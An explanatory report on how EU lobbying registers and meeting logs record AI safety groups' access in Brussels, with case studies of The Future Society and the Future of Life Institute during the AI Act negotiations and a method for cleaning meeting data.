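# What EU lobbying registers and meeting logs show about AI safety groups' access in Brussels

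## How lobbying is recorded in Brussels

Lobbying means trying to influence laws and policies through contact with the people who make them. Companies, trade associations, unions, charities and universities all lobby the European Union, most visibly in Brussels, where its main institutions sit. The EU keeps a public database of these organisations, the Transparency Register, and many of its officials and legislators must publish a list of the lobbyists they meet. The register held 17,269 organisations in April 2026, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), an article for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. AI safety groups, which are nonprofits whose stated main concern is severe or large-scale harm from advanced AI, lobbied on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. So did technology companies and digital-rights groups, which are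 nonprofits concerned mainly with privacy, discrimination and other fundamental rights.

These records mostly contain evidence of access, meaning contact with an official or legislator in which a group can put its case. Journalists and watchdog groups often use them to judge who has power over a law. Influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the group. Suppose a nonprofit meets an official in March, and the official's draft in May contains a clause the nonprofit wanted. The meeting proves access, but proving influence would require showing that the clause would otherwise have been missing. The official may have planned it in February or heard the same request from ten other organisations. A group can also have influence with hardly any meetings, for instance if a legislator reads its paper and copies a paragraph. Kergueno (2025) likewise warns that "access does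 not equal legislative impact" when presenting a set of meeting counts in *New data, more corporate access?*.

### Three institutions

Most EU laws start in the European Commission, the EU's executive. Each of its 27 Commissioners has a small personal political staff, called a cabinet. Below the Commissioners and their cabinets are the permanent departments, called Directorates-General. A Director-General leads each one, followed by directors and heads of unit, and policy officers in the units do much of the drafting. The Commission then sends its proposal to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which amend it separately, negotiate a common text and must both approve it.

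In Parliament, a committee appoints one Member of the European Parliament (MEP) as rapporteur to draft Parliament's changes to a proposed law and lead its negotiations. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who follow the proposal and negotiate over it. The Council represents the national governments. Its ministers take the formal decisions, but national officials first work through each text in one of more than 150 working parties and other preparatory bodies (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Business lobbies dominate secret channel to influence Council*, 2021). The country holding the six-month rotating presidency chairs the working parties, sets their agendas and decides whether to invite outside speakers.

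The Commission publishes the most about its contacts with lobbyists. Commissioners, cabinet members and managers down to head of unit list their meetings and publish minutes. MEPs list their meetings but do not have to publish minutes.

The Council publishes very little about its meetings with lobbyists. *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a presentation by three officials who work on the register, sets out the Council's rules. An organisation must register before it can meet the Secretary-General or a Director-General of the Council's secretariat, take part in thematic briefings or speak at public events. But a 2024 European Court of Auditors report comparing the three institutions found no requirement for those officials to publish their meetings. Much looser arrangements apply to the national diplomats who do the negotiating. Member states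 have promised that, during their country's presidency and the six months before it, their ambassador to the EU and the ambassador's deputy will meet only registered lobbyists and will publish those meetings. The promise therefore covers only two of the 27 delegations at any given time.

### What a register entry contains

The Commission and Parliament opened a joint register in 2011. The Council joined under the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, which has been in force since 1 July 2021. The agreement binds only the three institutions that signed it. No EU law obliges an organisation to register, although the agreement's title describes the register as mandatory. Instead, each institution refuses certain kinds of contact to unregistered organisations, a principle that officials call conditionality.

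An entry begins with contact details and the category of organisation, such as company, trade association, NGO or think tank. Applicants choose the category themselves. The World Economic Forum, known for its annual gathering of billionaires in Davos, labels itself an NGO (Kergueno 2025). The choice matters because analysts later use the category to sort meetings into "corporate" and "civil society".

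The organisation also states how many people it has lobbying the EU and how much of their time each spends on it, choosing from 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. These percentages add up to its total lobbying time in full-time equivalents (FTE). A group with one full-time lobbyist, one at half time and one at a quarter has three lobbyists and 1.75 FTE. These figures are the organisation's own yearly estimates. The entry also names the person legally responsible for the organisation, the person in charge of EU relations and anyone with a pass to enter Parliament.

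The organisation also lists the EU laws and policies it tries to influence, its fields of interest, the networks it belongs to and any seats it holds on Commission expert groups. It does not have to divide its staff or budget between policy files. A think tank that works on AI, trade and energy therefore reports one FTE figure for all three, and readers cannot tell from the entry how much of that staff time goes to AI.

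Organisations disclose different financial information depending on whose interests they say they represent. Companies, trade associations and others that promote their own or their members' interests estimate their annual spending on EU lobbying and report it as a bracket. The brackets start below €10,000, widen as the amounts grow and end at €10 million or more, so a company that spends €10 million and one that spends €20 million fall in the same bracket. Consultancies and law firms that lobby for clients declare what each client paid, also in brackets.

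Organisations that do not represent commercial interests declare their total budget for the last financial year and their main types of funding. They must also name any contributor who gave more than 10 percent of that budget, if the contribution was above €10,000. A nonprofit with a budget of €3 million would have to name a donor who gave €350,000 but not one who gave €250,000. All registrants declare EU grants towards their running costs.

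An organisation can avoid the funding rules because it declares for itself whose interests it represents. When the European Court of Auditors examined the whole register in October 2022, it found that 1,207 of the 3,529 registrants in the NGO category had disclosed no funders because they had declared that they represented their own or their members' interests. The auditors found no evidence that anyone had systematically checked these declarations for entries that predate the 2021 agreement, though some of the organisations may well speak for their members.

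The register's secretariat, a joint team from the three institutions, checks the entries, which took about ten full-time posts in 2022. Before the 2021 agreement, an entry went online as soon as an organisation submitted it. Now the secretariat first checks that the applicant is real, carries out relevant activities, is not exempt and has accepted the code of conduct. Organisations already on the register get a full check only if the secretariat selects them or someone complains. Navarro and colleagues report 3,536 checks on new applications and 4,441 on existing entries in 2024. By November 2025, the secretariat had made over 6,000 checks on new applications that year and over 1,800 on existing entries. This shift towards new applications probably reflects a rush to register, since 4,112 organisations joined in 2025 as the institutions tightened their rules.

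Registrants are responsible for the accuracy of their entries and must update them once a year. The secretariat can suspend or remove an entry, and in serious cases bar the organisation from returning for up to two years, but it cannot fine anyone. Between 2019 and 2022 it removed an average of 990 registrants a year after quality checks or missed updates. The auditors counted only six removals that followed a complaint and an investigation. They also criticised the secretariat for working without rules of procedure. These rules have since appeared in the EU Transparency Register's *Documents* list, dated 25 August 2026.

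### The disclosure rules by date

On 25 November 2014 the Commission decided that Commissioners and their cabinets would publish their meetings with lobbyists, and a companion decision covered Directors-General. Watchdog groups usually call these high-level meetings. For the next ten years they were the only Commission meetings that officials had to disclose. That period includes the AI Act's whole passage, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the law's entry into force in August 2024.

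Agence Europe's *European Parliament endorses rule on publication of meetings between MEPs and lobbyists* reports that Parliament took its first step on 31 January 2019, by 496 votes to 114 with 33 abstentions. From then on, rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists for each report they worked on. Other MEPs were told only that they "should" do so.

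The register adopted its present financial categories on 20 September 2021. Before then, every registrant estimated its annual lobbying costs. Non-commercial organisations now give only a total budget, which includes rent, research, events and work outside the EU. If a technology company declares €5 million in lobbying costs and an AI safety group declares a €5 million budget, the group may be spending only a small fraction of that amount on Brussels. LobbyFacts, a watchdog database, has criticised the change as confusing and calls for every registrant to state its annual lobbying spend again. The closest remaining common measure is full-time equivalents (FTE), which all types of registrant report.

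In December 2022 allegations emerged that Qatar had unlawfully influenced current and former MEPs, a scandal known as Qatargate. One NGO involved in the affair had co-hosted a conference with Parliament services in June 2022 without being in the register, which the rules then allowed. Since mid-2023, Parliament has required co-hosts and active guests at events on its premises to register first.

The European Parliament adopted a broader reform on 13 September 2023. Its *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2023), in force since 1 November 2023, require every MEP to publish scheduled meetings on parliamentary business with lobbyists and with authorities of non-EU countries, including meetings that an assistant attends on the MEP's behalf. MEPs can withhold a meeting if publication would endanger someone, or for other compelling reasons, but must then declare it to Parliament's President.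 The reform came too late to cover much of Parliament's work on the AI Act. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, and most MEPs did not have to publish any meetings while they were writing their amendments.

The same reform required rapporteurs to attach to each report a list of those who had given them input. In June 2025, the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure concerning the declaration of input* (2025) narrowed this duty to lobbyists and non-EU authorities whose input the rapporteur included in the report. This list comes closer than any other disclosure to showing influence, because it covers input that reached the text. But it relies on the rapporteur's own account, and a name on it does not show that the rapporteur would have written something different without that input.

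On 4 December 2024, the Commission adopted the largest extension of its rules on meetings with lobbyists, in two decisions that have applied since 1 January 2025. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) covers Commissioners and cabinets, as before. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) covers all "staff holding management functions": the Secretary-General, Directors-General, their deputies, directors and heads of unit. They may all meet only registered lobbyists, so far as the register's rules apply to the organisation. Within two weeks of a meeting, they must publish its date, place and subject, and the names of the official and the organisation. They must also publish minutes, which the older rules did not require.

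Published headcounts for this change differ. Writing for Transparency International EU, Kergueno wrote in 2025 of some 1,100 extra officials, and in 2026 put the number covered by the rules at over 1,400. The Commission's decision lists the types of post whose holders must publish, but gives no headcount. *Success for Lobby Transparency* (Freund, 2024), a statement by a Green MEP, gives a breakdown: around 400 people had to publish under the old rules, and the decision added 1,100, for a total of over 1,500. So 1,100 is the number added, while 1,400 and 1,500 are estimates of the total. Bion's news report, *von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules*, gives the same 400 and 1,100 but credits Freund for the 1,100, so it is not an independent count.

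Parliament has since extended similar duties to its own administration. Under its Bureau's decision of 5 May 2025, managers from team leader to Secretary-General can meet lobbyists only if they are registered, a rule in force since 1 September 2025, and must declare each scheduled meeting within 30 days. Since May 2025, accredited lobbyists have also had to state why they are entering Parliament (Eunews, 2025). MEPs may still meet unregistered organisations.

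These dates affect comparisons between years, because the number of published meetings has risen steeply since December 2024 and much of the rise comes from officials who had never had to report meetings before.

### What stays out of the record

The Council is the biggest gap in these records. An AI safety group could spend a year meeting the national diplomats who negotiate a law in a Council working party, and almost none of those meetings would appear in any EU log. The same goes for visits to ministries in national capitals, although some countries, including Germany and France, have their own lobbying registers. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2021 that Council presidencies had also been bringing lobbyists, mostly from business, into working party meetings, and that the Council's secretariat had not produced the guidelines it had promised in July 2019.

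The Commission's duty to publish meetings with lobbyists does not apply below head of unit, so policy officers can meet a lobbyist without a manager present and publish nothing. The Commission strongly recommends that they first check whether a group is registered, but they may still meet one that isn't. These rules leave a serious gap in the record for a technical law, because the officer who drafts a clause is often the person a specialist most wants to talk to.

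Most calls and emails go unrecorded, whatever the official's rank. The European Court of Auditors noted that under its earlier rules the Commission counted videoconferences and conference calls as meetings, but not one-to-one phone calls. None of the three institutions counted email exchanges. The auditors recommended that the institutions also publish unscheduled meetings if lobbying took place. The Commission's 2024 decisions still exempt "spontaneous" meetings, along with private and social ones.

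Another exemption could matter more for AI safety groups. When the institutions make a direct and specific request for factual information, data or expertise, the rules do not cover submissions that answer it or meetings held for that purpose. Officials who work on AI often need technical help, and nonprofits that employ researchers can supply it. If an official asks such a group how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, the conversation may never appear in a log, even though it gives the group an unusually good opportunity to shape the official's thinking.

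Even people who must declare their meetings do not always do so. In *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, an analysis for Transparency International EU, Porche (2025) found that 88 MEPs had declared no meetings since taking office the year before. Some may have met no lobbyists, but Porche thought it more plausible that they had failed to declare their meetings. One of the most common subjects in the logs was "exchange of views", which does not identify the topic.

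The institutions had agreed to review the 2021 agreement by July 2025. In November 2025, the EU Transparency Register website published the recommendations and minutes of a working group on revising the agreement.

### The sites that republish the data

The official records are spread over many web pages, and most researchers use copies that other organisations have assembled. LobbyFacts, a joint project of the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, copies register entries and the Commission's published meetings, and lets users rank organisations by lobbying spend or number of meetings. Its archive of register data goes back to February 2012. The official website has been worse at keeping old data. The auditors found that the secretariat had removed one lobbyist in May 2020 for missing its annual update. After the lobbyist registered again in June under a new number,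 none of its earlier information was public. LobbyFacts does not correct the official data, so it repeats any mistakes.

Integrity Watch EU, run by Transparency International EU, updates daily and combines the EU lobbying register with records of meetings held by Commission officials and MEPs. The site lists a meeting once for each organisation that attended, so a meeting with three organisations appears three times. The number of rows can therefore exceed the number of meetings that took place.

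The Parliament data on Integrity Watch EU also lists some organisations under several names, because MEPs enter about half of their meetings in Parliament's system as free text instead of linking to the register. Transparency International EU has found itself listed under its official name, "Transparency International liaison office to the EU", and also as "Transparency EU" and "TI Europe". Anyone who searches for a small nonprofit under one name may miss some of its meetings, so a low count is unreliable without a search for the group's other names.

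Parltrack republishes Parliament's legislative records. Its page on the 2021 register agreement, for example, summarizes Parliament's position and links to the committee report and final decision. Other pages, such as *Parliament's Rules of Procedure*, show the amendments that an individual MEP proposed. A researcher can compare these amendments with a lobby group's position paper. Matching wording is better evidence of influence than a meeting, though the wording in both may come from a third text.

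### One meeting, from request to published row

In a hypothetical case, an AI safety group wants to discuss testing requirements with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots. On 2 March it emails a head of unit and gives its registration number, as the code of conduct requires. The head of unit looks the group up in the register. If it had no entry, she would have to refuse the request until it registered. They agree to hold a video call on 16 March. The group brings a colleague from a second nonprofit, and two policy officers join the head of unit.

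After the call, one of the officers writes the minutes. The Commission released its template for them, along with its internal guidance, after a journalist requested the documents (Fanta, 2025, *New rules regarding meetings with interest representatives*). By 30 March the department must publish the date, the location, the head of unit's name and function, the names of the two nonprofits and the subject, perhaps "AI Act implementation". The minutes add the main points and positions from the call, and any conclusions. Neither the published entry nor the minutes name the two policy officers or the people who spoke for the nonprofits, because the Commission does not publish their personal data. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has suggested that the Commission restore the option of asking lobbyists to disclose their names.

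Integrity Watch EU adds the new data in its daily update and lists the call under each nonprofit, so one meeting appears as two. The following week a policy officer phones the group with a question, and the group emails him four pages of suggested wording. Neither the phone call nor the email appears in the data. A journalist could request the email under the EU's access-to-documents rules, but would first have to suspect that it existed.

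## The Future Society: seven listed meetings

The Future Society is a Boston-based nonprofit that works on AI governance and has focused since 2023 on safeguards for advanced AI systems. It joined the EU register on 11 September 2018. It says it tries to influence policy files including the AI Act, a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how providers of general-purpose AI can meet their AI Act duties. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a data card that combines the group's register entry as of 23 September 2024 with the Commission's published meetings, lists seven high-level meetings, though the true number is probably six.

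### The seven rows

| Date | Official | Cabinet | Subject | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2024 | Werner Stengg | Margrethe Vestager | AI Act governance and implementation | Brussels |
| 11 March 2024 | Werner Stengg | Margrethe Vestager | Implementation of the AI Act and set-up of the AI Office | Online |
| 30 November 2023 | Werner Stengg | Věra Jourová | AI Act | Video call |
| 23 November 2023 | Maurits-Jan Prinz | Thierry Breton | AI Act | Video call |
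| 6 October 2023 | Werner Stengg | Věra Jourová | AI Act | Video call |
| 24 August 2022 | Dimitri Lorenzani | Maroš Šefčovič (Energy Union) | Strategic foresight | Video call |
| 24 August 2022 | Dimitri Lorenzani | Maroš Šefčovič (Interinstitutional Relations and Foresight) | Strategic foresight | Video call |

The two rows for 24 August 2022 differ only in the portfolio they give for Šefčovič. One lists Energy Union, which was his job in the previous Commission that left office in 2019. In a note dated 1 July 2024, LobbyFacts warned users about such pairs. The Commission seems to change some detail of a meeting after first publishing it, and the LobbyFacts database then stores the changed version as a new meeting. The Commission may have corrected the portfolio here. It is much less likely that the group held two calls on strategic foresight with the same official on the same day.

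Portfolios change often enough to make this a recurring problem. Šefčovič's changed again in October 2023, when he took on the European Green Deal after another Commissioner resigned (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023).

Without the duplicate, the group had one meeting on strategic foresight (long-term planning) and five on the AI Act. Only the last was in person. No row lists a Commissioner or Director-General, so all of these "high-level" meetings were with cabinet members.

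### One official under two Commissioners

Stengg attended four of the five AI Act meetings, two as a member of Jourová's cabinet and two as a member of Vestager's. Vestager, the Executive Vice-President in charge of digital policy, went on leave on 5 September 2023 to run for president of the European Investment Bank, and Jourová took over her digital role (The National, 2023). The bid failed, and *Vestager to return to EU Commission* (Crofts, 2023) reported on 8 December that she was coming back. The two meetings listed under Jourová took place during Vestager's leave, and the other two came after it. Stengg therefore probably kept the same job throughout, with Vestager's digital staff working under Jourová for those three months, although this is an inference from the dates.

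The Future Society therefore discussed the AI Act with three cabinets but only two people, Stengg and Prinz. Prinz worked for Breton, the Commissioner for the Internal Market.

The Future Society had four meetings with Werner Stengg in under nine months. *Werner Stengg*, a profile on the website of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, lists AI among his responsibilities in Vestager's cabinet, along with online platforms, data, media, intellectual property and space. Any organisation that wanted to discuss AI with that cabinet would probably have ended up talking to him. The meetings show that the group could get repeat access to the official who handled its subject, which many small nonprofits would be glad of. They don't show whether he found the group unusually useful or gave as much time to everyone who asked. A researcher could investigate this by listing all of Stengg's published meetings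 on AI over the same months and counting how often other organisations met him.

### The timing of the meetings

Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on the AI Act during the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, after almost six months of talks, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023). The Future Society had calls with Stengg nine weeks before the deal, Prinz about two weeks before, and Stengg again eight days before. That year, 86 percent of high-level Commission meetings on AI were with industry, by the count in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023).

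By the autumn of 2023 the disputed points in the AI Act were clear, and an official in the talks could immediately use a good argument or a suggested compromise from a lobbyist. But Parliament and the Council had already adopted their positions, and the Commission could not impose a text on them. Much more of the law was still open in the two and a half years between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and October 2023, but the card lists no AI Act meetings from that period. The group may have spent that time talking to MEPs, national governments or policy officers in the Commission, but none of those contacts would appear on the card.

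The two meetings in 2024 came too late to affect the main text. The first was on 11 March, two days before Parliament voted on the finished law, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The second was in June, about five weeks before the law entered into force. Both subject lines mention implementation, and the March one also mentions setting up the AI Office. The Commission had far more control over these questions than over the final negotiations, so the 2024 meetings may have given the group a better chance of influence than those held just before the deal.

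### What the rows leave out

None of the rows shows who asked for the meeting, how long it lasted, who spoke for the group, what anyone said, or what Stengg, Prinz or Lorenzani did afterwards. Minutes might have recorded some of this, but the Commission did not have to publish any until 2025.

The Future Society's register entry lists specific targets and adds other AI files "upon request from policymakers", so Stengg may have asked for the meeting himself. If he invited the group to explain how developers can test a model for dangerous capabilities, he presumably already valued its expertise. The meeting would be much weaker evidence of the group's standing if the group had to write to him five times to get a call.

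The final law contained things the group wanted. In *TFS supports the approval of the AI Act*, The Future Society praised the testing and cybersecurity requirements for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and the creation of the AI Office. It had also published memos with recommendations on both subjects. But this doesn't show that the group shaped the law, since others were also asking for rules on these models. A stronger test would be to take a specific recommendation from a memo published before 6 October 2023, look for it in the negotiating drafts from before and after each call, and check whether anyone else had proposed it first.

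### Staff and funders

The Future Society declared that four people worked on EU policy: its executive director, its director for European AI governance, a senior associate and an analyst. One did so at 75 percent of full time, two at 50 percent and one at 25 percent, which adds up to two full-time posts. The group explained that this figure also covers research and interviews, so direct contact with officials must have taken less time than that. None of the four had a pass to enter Parliament, and the entry lists the same Boston address for the head office and the EU office.

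The Future Society declared a total budget of €1,990,992 for 2023 and named five funders. All data on LobbyFacts is self-declared except Parliament passes and Commission meetings, according to Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a set of training slides for journalists.

| Funder | Amount in 2023 | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 37.7% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 18.9% |
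| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18.3% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 13.8% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 7.8% |

This is more than the register requires, since the McGovern grant was below the threshold of 10 percent of the budget. But the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, for instance, passes on money for individual donors, so the entry may not name the person who chose to support The Future Society.

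The group's reported funding also seems to exceed its budget. The five contributions total €1,921,000, or 96.5 percent of the budget, but the group reported that sponsors of its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, together provide around 10 to 12.5 percent of its yearly revenue. Some of the named funders may also have sponsored the conference, or the group may have spent less than it received that year.

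The grant from the Future of Life Institute matters for any count of AI safety groups because the institute also lobbied on the AI Act. If both organisations made the same argument to Stengg, he might have taken it as coming from two independent sources, even though the institute was funding almost a fifth of The Future Society's budget. The grant does not prove that they coordinated, and The Future Society states in its entry that it represents only its own interests.

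### Contacts since September 2024

The count of six Commission meetings ends on 23 September 2024, a few months before the Commission widened its disclosure rules, so a later total would not be directly comparable with it.

More recently, the group met Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, on 13 January 2026, according to MP of the Week's *Brando BENIFEI* (2026), an unofficial copy of his published log. Benifei had been one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the original AI Act. The subject was the Digital Omnibus on AI, a proposal to amend and simplify that law, and 15 days later he became a shadow rapporteur on it. A December 2025 meeting with the engineering company Siemens is the only other one of the 199 in his log that carries the proposal's file number.

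This time the group got its meeting early, ten weeks before Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026. Parliament reached a deal with the Council on 7 May and approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

The group does not appear in the log of Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who was a rapporteur on the same proposal. MP of the Week's *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026) lists 187 meetings up to May 2026, including 19 held as rapporteur on this file. Parliament has more than 700 members, so two logs cannot give the group's total meetings with MEPs. They show at least one since the 2024 card, which should be counted separately because Parliament's disclosure rules differ from the Commission's.

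### How to clean a list of meetings

1. Download the list and note its date and which officials it covers. For Commission meetings, compare it with Integrity Watch EU's *Commission Meetings*, a table that gives the date, host, portfolio, subject and organisation.

2. Search for every spelling of the group's name. McNamara's log has a meeting with "Safer-AI", marked as unregistered, while Benifei's has one with "SaferAI", marked as registered. Both almost certainly mean the same French AI safety nonprofit.

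3. Sort the rows by date and official. If two rows share a date, an official and a subject, count them as one meeting, even if the portfolio differs. Keep rows with different dates. Stengg's calls of 6 October and 30 November 2023 have the same subject but were separate meetings.

4. Mark large events. One row in MP of the Week's *Axel VOSS* (2026), the log of a German MEP, lists more than 120 organisations for a single date in September 2025, SaferAI among them. Being one of 120 names on a list is very different from having a private meeting.

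5. Count repeated contact by the official's name, and check for reshuffles before treating two cabinets as two contacts.

6. Sort by subject, and be careful with filters for an MEP's role. Benifei's log lists him as an ordinary member at his meeting with The Future Society, because he had not yet become shadow rapporteur. A search for meetings with shadow rapporteurs would miss it.

7. Report the number of listed meetings as well as the number of distinct ones, and keep the rows you merged so that others can check them. For Commission meetings since January 2025, the published minutes may settle doubtful cases.

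## The Future of Life Institute: few listed meetings and a reputation for influence

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all AI. Its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. LobbyFacts lists seven high-level Commission meetings for it, the same number as for The Future Society, which it helps fund. But it has a much bigger reputation for influence. In November 2022 Politico reported that the institute had prevailed over Google and Microsoft in a fight over the AI Act, which the institute wanted to cover general-purpose AI.

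Seven meetings can't easily explain a victory over two of the world's largest companies. Either the institute did most of its lobbying elsewhere or other forces produced much of the result, and there is some evidence for both.

### Six people and seven meetings

The institute joined the EU register on 24 June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on an online forum, Brakel and Uuk (2022) wrote that they had started work in Brussels that May and were the institute's only two EU staff. By early 2026 the institute declared six people whose lobbying added up to 3.25 full-time equivalents (FTE). The Future Society declared four people and two FTE in 2024.

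The team may have been growing until recently. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026), a fact-check on a reference site, compared an older record of five people and 2.5 FTE with the newer figures. It treated the gap as a minor discrepancy, but for such a small team it is a 30 percent increase in lobbying time. Comparisons of groups by FTE are therefore more reliable when all the figures come from the same date.

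The total of seven meetings needs the same care as The Future Society's, which included one meeting listed twice. It also leaves out Parliament. The MP of the Week copy of Brando Benifei's log and the site's copy of Michael McNamara's contain four more meetings with the institute:

| Date | MEP | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Brando Benifei | Implementation of the AI Act |
| 5 February 2025 | Brando Benifei | AI Liability Directive |
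| 21 February 2025 | Michael McNamara | AI Act implementation |
| 20 March 2025 | Brando Benifei | AI (with the university KU Leuven) |

The institute had four listed meetings with two MEPs in just over six weeks, compared with seven with the Commission's senior officials and cabinets in almost five years. Benifei's meetings on 4 and 5 February count as two because they have different subjects and he attended the second as shadow rapporteur on the liability proposal. The institute shared the March meeting with a university, which probably left it less time to make its own case.

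Neither log lists a meeting with the institute after March 2025, even in the months in 2026 when McNamara was a rapporteur on the Digital Omnibus on AI. The institute may have spoken to other MEPs or to McNamara's staff about the omnibus.

### Missing money and expired passes

LobbyFacts gives the institute's lobbying costs as "none declared" because non-commercial organisations have no cost field to fill in on the register. The institute volunteered the number in a free-text field of its entry, where it says it spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including staff salaries and fees to Dentons Global Advisors, a consultancy.

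A ranking by lobbying costs uses only the cost field, not the free text, so a trade association that declares €30,000 would appear above the institute, which spent about 15 times as much. Treating "none declared" as zero would be a worse mistake, because every average or total for AI safety groups would be too low. It would also favour the groups in any comparison with industry by making them look poorer than they are.

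Charting the total budget instead would produce the opposite error and make the institute look like one of the biggest lobbyists in Brussels. The institute's February 2026 entry in Germany's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), lists about €20.3 million in donations for 2024, almost all from one donor, the Lightcone Foundation. The €446,619 for EU advocacy equals about 2 percent of that income.

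The consultancy creates two smaller problems. If Dentons declares the fees the institute pays it in its own entry, adding the two entries together will count that money twice. A consultant could also meet an official on the institute's behalf, and a search for the institute's name might miss that meeting.

The card has a similar weakness with Parliament passes. It shows no live passes for the institute but lists several that have expired. The EU Transparency Register's guidelines require an organisation to register before it can apply for long-term access to Parliament. Each pass has an end date, so the live count can fall to zero because a staff member left or a renewal was late. Longterm Wiki had recorded three passes but found none when it checked the entry in March 2026, and it attributed the difference to timing.

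Ranking groups by live passes would place the institute level with a group that had never entered Parliament. Counting every pass it ever held would exaggerate its presence, because one person's renewals appear as separate records. The number of people who held a valid pass at any time in a given year is a fairer measure, but it still shows only how easily staff can enter the building. Visitors can enter without a long-term pass, and Tegmark made the institute's best-known appearance in Parliament by video link.

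### How general-purpose AI entered the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. Software for sorting job applications would count as high-risk, for example, and its provider would have to meet a list of requirements. This approach worked badly for a large language model, which can sort job applications, write poems or summarise medical notes. The proposal had no specific rules for such models.

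In November 2021 Slovenia, which held the Council presidency, circulated a compromise text that covered general-purpose AI systems. It proposed that a company that only sold such a system would have no duties under the Act, while a company that turned the system into a high-risk product would have to meet the requirements. For example, a small firm in Lyon that built hospital software on an American model might have had to vouch for the accuracy of a model it couldn't inspect.

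Tegmark attacked this exemption at a Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022. The institute's own newsletter, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), described the hearing as the institute's debut there. Tegmark asked the EU to apply Article 15 of the draft, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to general-purpose systems. He argued that the exemption would move liability from the American or Chinese owners of these systems to the European companies that used them.

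Two months later France, which had taken over the Council presidency in January, proposed bringing general-purpose systems into the Act. Developers of these systems would have to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and run a risk management system. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, reported this under the headline "France backs major FLI position" and said the institute had wanted the change since the first draft. The newsletter claimed only that France agreed with the institute, not that the institute had persuaded it.

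The Council's negotiating position, adopted in December 2022, covered general-purpose systems but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements would apply to them. In June 2023 Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of foundation models, its term for large models that others can adapt to many uses. The December 2023 deal placed some duties on providers of all general-purpose models and stricter ones on those whose models posed systemic risks.

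Politico's report thus came out before the hardest negotiations. By November 2022 the institute's side was ahead on whether the Act should cover general-purpose AI at all, against companies that, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, had lobbied to leave advanced systems unregulated. But most of the content of the rules was still undecided, so the report doesn't support crediting the institute with the final chapter on general-purpose models.

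### How much credit the institute deserves

The institute has a reasonable case. It raised the issue early, when, according to Brakel and Uuk, very few people were working on it. With so few others involved, a two-person team could plausibly have made a difference. The French text also closely resembled what Tegmark had asked for, since accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are the subjects of Article 15.

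The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. The Commission's proposal already included Article 15 as a requirement for high-risk systems, so any official who wanted to bring general-purpose systems under the law would have found it there. The French text also required risk management, which the newsletter's account of Tegmark's speech does not mention. A phrase that the French text shared only with the institute's earlier papers would be much better evidence.

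Besides the hearing, Jones described a workshop on general-purpose AI for parliamentary assistants, held shortly before the French proposal, with the law professor Lilian Edwards. Uuk presented the case for regulation there, with concrete proposals. But the assistants worked for MEPs, while the French government made its proposal as chair of the Council. French officials may have followed the debate in Parliament, or the institute may have made its case to them directly.

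France had its own reasons to act. Most of the leading general-purpose systems in 2022 came from American companies, and many French firms were likely to be their customers. Moving duties from customers to developers would have suited France even if no nonprofit had asked for it. Tegmark appealed to the same interest with his point about liability, so he may have given French officials a good argument for something they already wanted.

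Later events fit this explanation. The French AI developer Mistral was founded in April 2023, and that November France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models and calling for codes of conduct instead. If the institute had won France over to its view of AI risk in 2022, the change didn't last. A government could have taken both positions to protect its own companies, first those that bought AI and later one that developed it.

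Some MEPs also seem to have been sympathetic already. At the March 2022 hearing, Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading Parliament's work on the Act with Benifei, wanted the Act to have as few exclusions as possible. Jones took this as apparent support for the speakers who had criticised the exemption, but Tudorache could equally have held this view before he heard any of them. His notes or drafts from before 21 March would help to settle this, but a list of his meetings would not.

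Other speakers at the hearing made most of the case that the institute's Tegmark made by video link. Catelijne Muller, president of the nonprofit ALLAI, compared general-purpose AI to chemicals, whose makers can be liable even if they don't know what a buyer will use them for. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, argued that the Act wrongly assumed one system, one risk and one user. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted the large vendors to test their systems because the many smaller companies using them were less able to.

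The newsletter probably overstated the agreement, though. It grouped Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, with the speakers who supported Tegmark, but her quoted remarks were about a different duty, which would require organisations using high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights. The institute had backed an EDRi statement on the AI Act, but an accurate count of supporters of the general-purpose rules still requires checking what each speaker asked for.

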